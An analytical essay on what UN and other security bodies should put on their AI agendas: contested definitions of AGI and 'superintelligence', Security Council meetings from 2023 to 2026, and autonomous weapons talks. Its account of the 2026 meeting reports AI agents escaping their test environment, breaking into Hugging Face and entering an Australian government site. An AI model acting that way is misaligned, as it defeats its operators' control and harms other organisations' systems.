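# Narrow AI or AGI: What International Security Bodies Should Put on Their Agenda

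## The bodies, the terms and the question

International security bodies have begun to take up artificial intelligence (AI), but their members disagree about which kind of AI they should focus on. In September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres told the United Nations General Assembly that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as Boston 25 News reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* Within the hour, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. A day later Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

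Guterres and Amodei were talking about different kinds of AI system. "Killer robots" is the campaigners' name for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats usually discuss them together with decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Amodei was concerned with two other dangers, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat described in *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* (2026). One was misuse, for example by terrorists who want a biological weapon. The other was loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. He thought both were serious enough for the Council to address, and not only ministries of economy or technology.

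The camps are less distinct than they appear in the speeches. In the same address, Guterres also asked for "responsible pacing" of AI development. Henry Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago, complained to the Associated Press that Guterres had treated the subject as a science-fiction film and Trump had treated it as a non-issue. Hoffmann said the useful debate was about which mechanisms give people control of powerful autonomous systems.

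An agenda item here means a subject that a body has formally agreed to consider, with a question it could decide. Meetings are few and delegations are small, so these bodies have to choose between items. Should they give their time to the systems that armies and attackers already use, or to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the chance that people lose control of it? The answer depends partly on which body is asking, and a good deal on how the terms are defined.

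### The bodies

The Security Council has fifteen members and is responsible for maintaining international peace and security. Its decisions can bind every UN member, though any of the five permanent members can veto them. It held its first meeting on the risks of AI in 2023.

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are non-binding recommendations. They also all sit on its First Committee, which prepares the resolutions on disarmament and international security. In 2025 the Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss policy. The panel's forty experts assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects, but they can only advise. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025) reports that Iraq's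 delegate, speaking on that occasion for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, asked for fair access to AI, help in building capacity and a full part in making the rules. Much of the UN's membership therefore came to the subject worried about being left out, a separate concern from killer robots or AGI.

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. These talks began in Geneva in 2014 and now take place in a group of governmental experts that decides only by consensus. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, cover military AI more broadly, including decision support. They end in declarations that states can choose to endorse. NATO, an alliance of 32 states, agrees on principles for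 how its members' forces use AI.

The United States and China discuss AI outside all of these bodies. Just before Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, The Straits Times reported in *AI leaders to brief UN* that the two governments had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. At the meeting, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Axios (2026) then reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on the subject.

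### The terms

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising vehicles in drone video. A general-purpose model does many unrelated tasks, such as writing code, answering questions about contract law and operating other software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and it usually loses that status within a year or so. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

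AGI is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, though published definitions differ in what they measure and in the level of ability they require. Superintelligence, as researchers have long used the term, is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote the oldest of the influential definitions of AGI into its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This economic test requires a system to do the work better than people do, and largely by itself.

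In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) replaced the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. They grade a system on how well it performs and, separately, on how general it is. The lowest level above no AI, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the median of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at least the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A system counts as general if it reaches its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A narrow system can therefore rank above a general one on performance. The paper rates AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and Superhuman, and the chatbots of 2023 as general but only Emerging. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what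 most people had meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the psychology of human intelligence, the paper splits cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new memories, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

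Whether Anthropic's model Claude counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition used. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Amodei told the Security Council that four years earlier Claude could barely write a line of code, and that it now wrote most of the code at Anthropic and had solved famous mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. If we take this chief executive's account of his own product at face value, Claude is at least emerging AGI on the ladder of Morris and colleagues, since far weaker chatbots already were. Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, the new theorems would not raise the score, because GPT-5 already had every point available for mathematics. Claude would need the points for memory and the other abilities where GPT-5 fell short. By the standard of OpenAI's charter, Claude does not seem to be AGI yet, because writing one company's software is a small part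 of the world's valuable work, and Amodei himself put what he calls "a country of geniuses" in data centres a year or two away, perhaps less.

Depending on the definition, the same model on the same day is AGI, probably not AGI, or nearly AGI. A government that wanted to postpone an agenda item on AGI could choose a definition under which AGI does not yet exist, and one that wanted the item now could choose a definition under which it already does, without either disputing what the model can do.

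### "Super intelligence" in Washington

Superintelligence, the next term up the scale, has a worse problem because the US government recently adopted it as a name for AI in general. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* (2026) gives its usual meaning as a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that AI would now be "officially called super intelligence". A week later he signed an executive order to that effect. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the move as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

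The third section of the order, which Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that American law already gave "artificial intelligence". The definition covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It is so wide that, in American official usage, "Super Intelligence" now includes both a program that picks out trucks in drone video and a frontier model.

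The order is also somewhat inconsistent. Its first section justifies the new name by the abilities of "today's frontier systems", but its third section covers a far larger class. The order also gives the president's science adviser sixty days to propose a legal definition based on the abilities described in the first section, which might bring the term's meaning closer to frontier systems. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order imposes no obligations on private parties. Even so, the vocabulary is spreading through the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, has announced that it is updating its communications. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies also signed a White House Accord on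 Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on frontier models.

This is a practical nuisance for negotiators. A draft resolution asking states to prohibit superintelligence would ban machines that nobody has built if the word has its older sense, but would ban the software that reads number plates at a car park if read with the American order in hand. Spelling will not settle which meaning is intended, because delegates hear most of a debate rather than read it, and the Associated Press printed Trump's own speech with "super intelligence" in one sentence and "superintelligence" in another. The leaders who spoke after him kept to "artificial intelligence". Washington calls the new US-China dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese statement that The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* uses the name China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

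### What the two labels leave out

Even if everyone agreed on what "narrow AI" and "AGI" mean, the two terms would not cover every AI system. Business Today divides AI into three ascending levels: "today's single-task systems", human-level AI and superintelligence. That would have described AI fairly well in 2015, but it leaves out models that can both draft a legal brief and search a network for security flaws, yet that many researchers would not call AGI. Most of today's frontier models are of this kind.

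Much of what alarmed governments in 2026 came from these systems. In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People could ask how OpenAI had lost control of the agents without first settling whether they were AGI. UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026) reports that more than twenty leaders, most of them European, called ahead of the General Assembly for mandatory safeguards on "advanced" AI, a term that is not specific to either narrow AI or AGI.

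Loss of control can involve narrow AI as well as AGI. A European diplomat told Reuters, in a remark carried by The Straits Times, that the Council's September meeting was about AI escaping control in ways that affect international security, and gave the example of algorithms that interact with each other and trigger a war. Two quite simple programs could do that if each treated the other's reaction as an attack and nobody stepped in quickly enough. The example therefore supports discussing narrow military software as much as AGI.

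One response is to stop using the general terms. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that nobody should discuss, criticise or regulate "AI" as such, in the military or anywhere else. They examine the different systems that armies have or may soon have. Some process intelligence, nominate targets, plan logistics, help to develop tactics or handle paperwork. Among weapons, they distinguish munitions that guide themselves over the last stretch after losing contact with their operator, weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and swarms. Their main claim is that an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. For example, the worry that a commander will defer too readily to a machine's recommendation applies to software that proposes targets, but not to a weapon that fires without making a recommendation.

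Their examples show that the word "AI" covers different systems even within one of these types, decision support. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, ship-tracking signals and social media, and Palantir says an officer can ask questions about the result in plain English. The officer needs to know how several models combine and where an error entered. Clearview AI offers Ukraine a face-recognition system which, the company claims, draws on two billion images from Russian social media. The pressing questions there are whether the match is right, which Wood and colleagues consider unclear, and whether the company had any right to the pictures.

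This advice seems sound for a body that deals with weapons, and it is easy to follow, since a delegation can write "software that recommends targets" as easily as "military AI". But the paper argues from classification and does not try to show that talks which used precise terms got further. It also sets aside the circumstances in which a system is used, which its authors concede usually matter more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is permissible.

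The advice is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The list sorts systems by what they were designed to do, and a general-purpose model is not designed for any single purpose. The same model may write briefings for an intelligence staff and attack code for a criminal, and its type is the same in both cases. For these models, some proposals replace the named system with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a rule or duty begins to apply. An agreement based on such a threshold would need verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying.

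## What the UN Security Council has discussed since 2023

The Security Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026, but none produced an agreed text. The speeches are still useful for choosing an agenda because they show which systems the speakers had in mind and which governments would resist a decision.

### How a subject reaches the Council

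The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in the alphabetical order of their English names. The president organises the month's programme, and most governments use their turn to hold a large meeting on a theme they care about, which diplomats call a signature event. All four formal meetings on AI took place because the country holding the presidency wanted one.

The first meeting followed the usual steps, according to its verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). On 14 July 2023 the British ambassador sent the Secretary-General a concept note, a short paper explaining why the host wants a meeting and what members might discuss. The Council met four days later and adopted the agenda without debate. The president then invited two outside speakers, or briefers, under rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure, which lets the Council hear anyone it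 considers competent on a subject. They were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The members spoke in turn after the briefers.

The agenda listed AI under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a standing item broad enough for almost any theme. The hosts of the three later meetings used the same item. A host can therefore introduce a new subject without first asking the Council to agree that it belongs there, unless another member objects and insists on a vote. This makes it easy to discuss AI but commits nobody to anything further. If an agenda item must include a question the body could decide, AI has hardly been one at the Council, because members came to give speeches and had no decision to make.

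Most meetings on a broad theme produce only a verbatim record. Sometimes all fifteen members agree on a presidential statement, which the president reads out on the Council's behalf. A binding decision requires a resolution, which members must vote on.

Members also host informal "Arria formula" discussions, which do not count as Council meetings. China told the 2023 meeting that it had held one on emerging technologies in 2021 and that this had first brought AI to the Council's attention. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists two more. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea hosted another in April 2025.

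| Formal meeting | Convener and chair | Briefers | Capabilities named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom (James Cleverly, then Barbara Woodward) | António Guterres, Jack Clark, Yi Zeng | Generating text and disinformation; cyberattack; help with biological and chemical weapons; autonomous weapons; superintelligence | No agreed text |
| 19 December 2024 | United States (Antony Blinken) | António Guterres, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | Drug discovery; disaster forecasting; cyberattack; surveillance | No agreed text |
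| 24 September 2025 | South Korea (Lee Jae Myung) | António Guterres, Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | Generative models; decision support; AI-enabled weapons | No agreed text |
| 23 September 2026 | France (Jean-Noël Barrot) | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue | Agents that evade control; cyberattack; help with biological weapons | No agreed text |

### July 2023: everything at once

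The British chair argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it might disrupt the strategic balance between states and the assumptions behind deterrence, raised the question of who is accountable for lethal decisions on the battlefield, was already spreading disinformation, and could help states or terrorists pursue weapons of mass destruction.

Guterres's proposals were just as broad. He asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that work without human control, to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and to consider a new UN body for AI, modelled on agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought the best approach would deal with existing problems and build the capacity to watch for future ones.

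Clark's request was much narrower. He told the members that nobody had standards, or even agreed good practice, for testing the most capable systems for misuse and safety flaws. Companies therefore knew far more about their products than governments did. He thought regulation had to start with the ability to measure what a system can do. Zeng proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI to cover both near-term and long-term problems, because experts would agree more easily than ambassadors would.

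Brazil doubted that the Council was the right place for most of this. Its ambassador said that AI, unlike many technologies with military uses, had developed mainly in civilian settings, and he thought it premature to treat it chiefly as a matter of peace and security. He said the Council should be ready to respond to incidents, but that the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was better suited to a long discussion. Switzerland wanted the Council to monitor AI actively and follow the Assembly on legal questions. The United States was comfortable with a larger role for the Council. Its delegate recalled that the Council already had experience with dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, and he welcomed further talks on when and how to act against misuse by governments or others.

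### Did anyone separate narrow AI from AGI?

Three days after the meeting, Glenn (2023) objected in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* that no speaker had distinguished between narrow, general and super-intelligent AI. He was writing for the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies long-term trends. He said some speakers had talked about future AI without explaining why it would need different rules from the narrow systems of the time. He counted Zeng's mention of superintelligence and the Chinese ambassador's remark about the limits of human understanding as partial exceptions.

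The verbatim record supports Glenn on vocabulary, at least from Guterres's opening speech to that of Switzerland, the eighth state to speak. None of these speakers set out the three classes or used the term "artificial general intelligence". The Chinese remark is a weaker exception than Glenn suggests, because the ambassador said that the *impacts* of AI might exceed human cognitive boundaries. That concerns how well people can foresee consequences, and it would apply to a simple trading algorithm too.

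Zeng, however, also distinguished superintelligence from the generative AI of 2023 and raised a different worry about each. He said that generative AI tools process information and seem intelligent but understand nothing, so people should not trust them with decisions. His worry about superintelligence was that nobody had yet given it a practical reason to protect humanity, and he said that a solution might take decades. Glenn also links Zeng's warning of human extinction to superintelligence alone, but Zeng told the Council that near-term AI carried that risk too.

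Mozambique's minister said that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. This is close to the kind of threshold that some governments and researchers now propose for general-purpose models. Because negotiations would depend on evidence of danger, states would not first have to agree on what counts as AGI.

The complaint is therefore accurate about the speakers' wording, though somewhat unfair to their thinking. The wording also caused a real problem. Speakers moved from chatbots to autonomous weapons to pathogens, often within a few sentences, and proposed remedies for "AI" as a whole. Brazil's ambassador read out a paragraph that ChatGPT had written for him and later called for binding norms on weapons, two subjects with little in common beyond the label "AI". Anyone drafting a resolution to create the UN body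 Guterres proposed would have had to guess which systems it was meant to oversee.

### December 2024 and September 2025

The American meeting of December 2024 similarly mixed its examples. Blinken, then US secretary of state, praised programs that find new antibiotics, predict natural disasters and identify crystal structures for batteries, according to *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. He also warned that AI could make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that repressive governments were using it to watch journalists. Most of these are uses of specialised systems. The two academic briefers, LeCun and Li, are computer scientists. In the British statement, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki congratulated the United States on the first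 General Assembly resolution about AI and on its international leadership in governing the technology, although the American position changed greatly within two years.

South Korea set a more exact subject for the next meeting. In the aims it circulated, which appear in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, it named generative models, decision-support systems and AI-enabled weapon platforms. This did part of what Glenn had asked for. He wanted systems ranked by ability, from narrow AI to superintelligence, while South Korea sorted them mainly by use. Sorting by use probably suits a body concerned with war better, since a delegate can ask what a targeting program did last month. It is less helpful for a model whose next use nobody has planned.

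South Korea's president chaired the session as an open debate, in which states outside the Council may also speak. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres, Bengio and Choi as the expected briefers. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, joined by video link and began by describing how AI systems had steadily become more capable. According to an automatic UN transcript, Guterres compared the task of shaping AI to nuclear arms control and aviation safety, and warned that time was running out.

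Most of the speakers quoted in *AI's double-edged sword*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, were thinking of systems already in use. The British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, listed the risks of miscalculation, unintended escalation and chatbots that stir up conflict. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted the Council to promote safeguards that keep people in charge of military uses. Others were more worried about exclusion. Somalia's president spoke of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations. According to the United Nations' official summary, *10005th Meeting (PM)*, Lammy also looked further ahead, saying that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives and politics.

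Members disagreed about who should make the rules, with some preferring central governance and others national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The next text on AI was a joint statement on AI and international peace and security, which Slovenia issued on 31 December 2025, as its two-year term ended, with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. These were four of the Council's fifteen members, and France was the only permanent one. The statement recognised AI's potential to transform the field and the significant risks of using it irresponsibly, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

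### September 2026: France narrows the subject

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The count is a poor guide to what states wanted from a security body, because a sentence about fair access to the technology counts as much as a warning of war. The UN's own account of the speeches emphasized access, along with control and accountability.

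Guterres and Trump, who both spoke that week, disagreed about whether AI was an emergency. A few days before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Trump mocked the idea that AI could "kill us all" and described it as a race with China. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports him telling the Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. But he also said the US government would watch the technology and use its existing law enforcement powers where necessary.

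France convened the Council the next day. The meeting was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, and its subject was narrower than that of any of the three earlier meetings. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the Council had jurisdiction because AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

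That argument is strong because it extends work the Council already does. In 2023, the United States itself pointed to the Council's record on dual-use technology. But the argument concerns misuse, in which a model helps a person with a harmful aim. It does not explain why the Council should concern itself with a system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. Supporters of the meeting gave other reasons for that. The European diplomat who spoke to Reuters imagined algorithms starting a war between them. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with its disobedient computer, and concluded that states should regulate AI as they had once regulated the atom.

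Two incidents were a better argument than the film for Council attention to loss of control. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and reached files that were not public. If a foreign intelligence service had done this, Australia could have treated it as a hostile act. The case for Council attention seems to rest on incidents like this one, which cross a border and might be mistaken for an attack by the affected state.

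### What the briefers asked for

Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for more than any other speaker. He wanted governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He also called for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He named three dangers that no country could contain alone: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power.

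In response to the suspicion that companies advertise the dangers of their products as marketing, Bengio said that the agents' behaviour over the summer was well documented and that independent experts had confirmed it. He also disputed the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, telling the ambassadors, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for assessing what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. He also wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could monitor it and keep it safe. He brought this to governments because,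 he said, laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He reminded the members that rival countries had cooperated over powerful new technologies before, according to Reuters reporting in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

Amodei recommended starting with "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation systems that keep up with the technology and common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reports that he also called for verification and an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as it needed to for safety, though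 he thought the problem was larger than any one company.

Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been attacked in July, was the least alarmed of the four about powerful AI itself. He saw the "biggest risk" in its unequal distribution, which could favour attackers over defenders and put a few companies and countries far ahead of everybody else. He therefore defended open-source models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Indian Express, he gave the example of his staff using a Chinese model to fight off the agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He asked for more transparency and for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, and he objected to science-fiction imagery that frightens the public.

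Incident reporting was the only request all four briefers made. Altman and Amodei both wanted standards for testing, which Clark had asked the Council to consider in 2023. None of these requests requires a definition of AGI. A government can report that an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, for example, without deciding how intelligent the agent was. France's choice of briefers also limited what the Council heard. None of the reported requests concerned autonomous weapons or targeting software, which had taken up a good part of the earlier meetings.

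The speakers had interests in what they recommended. Common tests would probably be cheaper for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have large staffs for such work, than for a new competitor. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it gains when governments regard them as a defence. Bengio has no frontier model to sell, though he helps run LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe-by-design AI. These interests don't make the requests bad, but they do suggest that the Council should also hear from people who would have to comply with the rules and did not help propose them.

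### Where the states stood

The United States rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He thought bodies like the Council should help states share good practice and build their own expertise, and that each country's representatives should then legislate for their own people. He pointed to domestic measures Washington had already taken, including tests of new models with the leading companies and clearinghouses for fixing software vulnerabilities.

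Kratsios's vocabulary was also new. He followed Trump in calling AI "superintelligence", and spoke of a prosperous future for "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence". Three years earlier, in the same chamber, Zeng had used the word for a future machine that humanity might need decades to make safe. Limiting the meeting to frontier AI had spared members a discussion of definitions, but they still did not share a vocabulary.

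China supported international action and spent much of its time attacking the United States without naming it. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised "certain major Powers" for trying to keep a monopoly on technology, and said that rival technical blocs would leave the world with incompatible standards and so endanger security. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for open-source development. China had said much of this in 2023, when his predecessor condemned "exclusive clubs" and asked for a guarantee that people could press a pause button at critical moments, while insisting that each country should have rules suited to its own conditions.

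Russia prioritized human control but wanted each state to decide what that control should be. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, its deputy ambassador said that any dialogue had to be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments. Limiting the dialogue to governments would presumably leave little room for the company executives who had just spoken. Russia had also been wary in 2023, when it opposed supranational bodies for AI and, in Glenn's interpretation, feared that Western powers would run them.

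The United Kingdom took the companies' warnings as a reason for governments to act. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said technology leaders had told governments plainly that they could not prevent disasters on their own, and he agreed with them. He asked for safe systems, openness from the companies and better preparation for accidents, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Barrot went further and called for common rules within the UN and a worldwide mechanism to govern AI.

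Among the permanent members, both the United States and Russia wanted to leave control to national governments, and either could veto a resolution. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* that the meeting had produced neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the pace of development. Incident reporting may have better prospects than the other proposals, because the United States was already discussing a notification system for serious AI incidents with China that week. It seems to have objected less to telling other governments about such incidents than to doing so through a global body.

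## Weapons, targeting software and nuclear command

The four briefers who addressed the Security Council in September 2026 reportedly made no requests about weapons. By then diplomats in Geneva had spent three years drafting rules for autonomous weapons, and the General Assembly had voted on military AI and on its use in nuclear command. Each use carries different risks. An autonomous weapon may attack the wrong target when nobody can stop it. Targeting software may lead an officer to approve an attack that the evidence does not justify. In nuclear command, a false warning or bad advice may reach a leader who has only minutes to respond.

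### What the Geneva group negotiated

In November 2023 the parties to the CCW told their group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so the group could discuss its contents before settling whether it would be legally binding. The group had up to twenty days of meetings for this across 2024 and 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). From 2024 the Dutch chair worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised from session to session, as described in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

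The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), begins with a characterisation, or non-binding working definition, of these weapons. It covers one or more weapons combined with other technology into a single system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

Whether the draft covers a weapon depends largely on those three verbs. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link to a drone on its final approach, and in some models software then steers the drone to a target the pilot has already picked on a screen. The draft does not seem to cover such a drone, because a person has identified and selected the target. It does seem to cover Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s and circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it, because the Harpy does all three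 things itself.

The word "lethal" also caused difficulty, because a weapon can destroy a vehicle without killing anyone. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the chair's several versions of a sentence meant to keep such weapons within the characterisation. Many delegations wanted a broad characterisation, since it bans nothing itself and the prohibitions come later in the text. A state with a weapons programme had reason to be more cautious, because a weapon outside the characterisation would not be subject to any of the later rules.

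The rules prohibit some uses outright and allow others under conditions. The November 2024 version would have prohibited states from using a weapon that operates without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It also affirmed that international humanitarian law applies. This law governs armed conflict and requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

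The group's 2023 report had made the vague term "context-appropriate" more concrete by calling on states to limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A commander can foresee fairly well what a weapon will hit if it is sent to attack warships within a marked stretch of sea for two hours, but not if it is sent to search for armed men in a city for a week.

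According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks states to ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and weapons that target people directly. Better engineering might reduce the technical problem behind the first ban, but the case for the second does not depend on error rates. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, said in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that an algorithm's life-and-death decisions are "not something that you can fix with better technology". A government worried mainly about mistakes can reasonably ask for tests and leave room for improvement, but no test result would satisfy someone who shares Hinds's objection.

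### The text of September 2026

The 128 parties reached consensus on a non-binding text early on 5 September 2026. The United States had sought flexibility, including in the passages on human judgement, according to the Reuters report *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* in The Straits Times. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final version includes a characterisation of autonomous weapons, a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

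It also lists what Russia, the United States and others had weakened or removed. They cut references to design and development, which suggests that the rules would apply mainly to how forces use weapons and little to what manufacturers build. They narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law, leaving out the human rights law that governs policing in peacetime. They also removed ethical considerations and references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

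The loss of those last four words may do the most damage, because they name properties that engineers can examine. "Human control" is harder to examine, and states were already interpreting it differently. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it permits autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, an officer who approved a mission in the morning might not need to exercise any further control over the weapon that afternoon.

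Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations despite the cuts.

### How states voted

Unlike the CCW group, the General Assembly and its First Committee decide by majority. They have voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and in 2025 the Assembly also voted on two broader texts.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
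|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
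| General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

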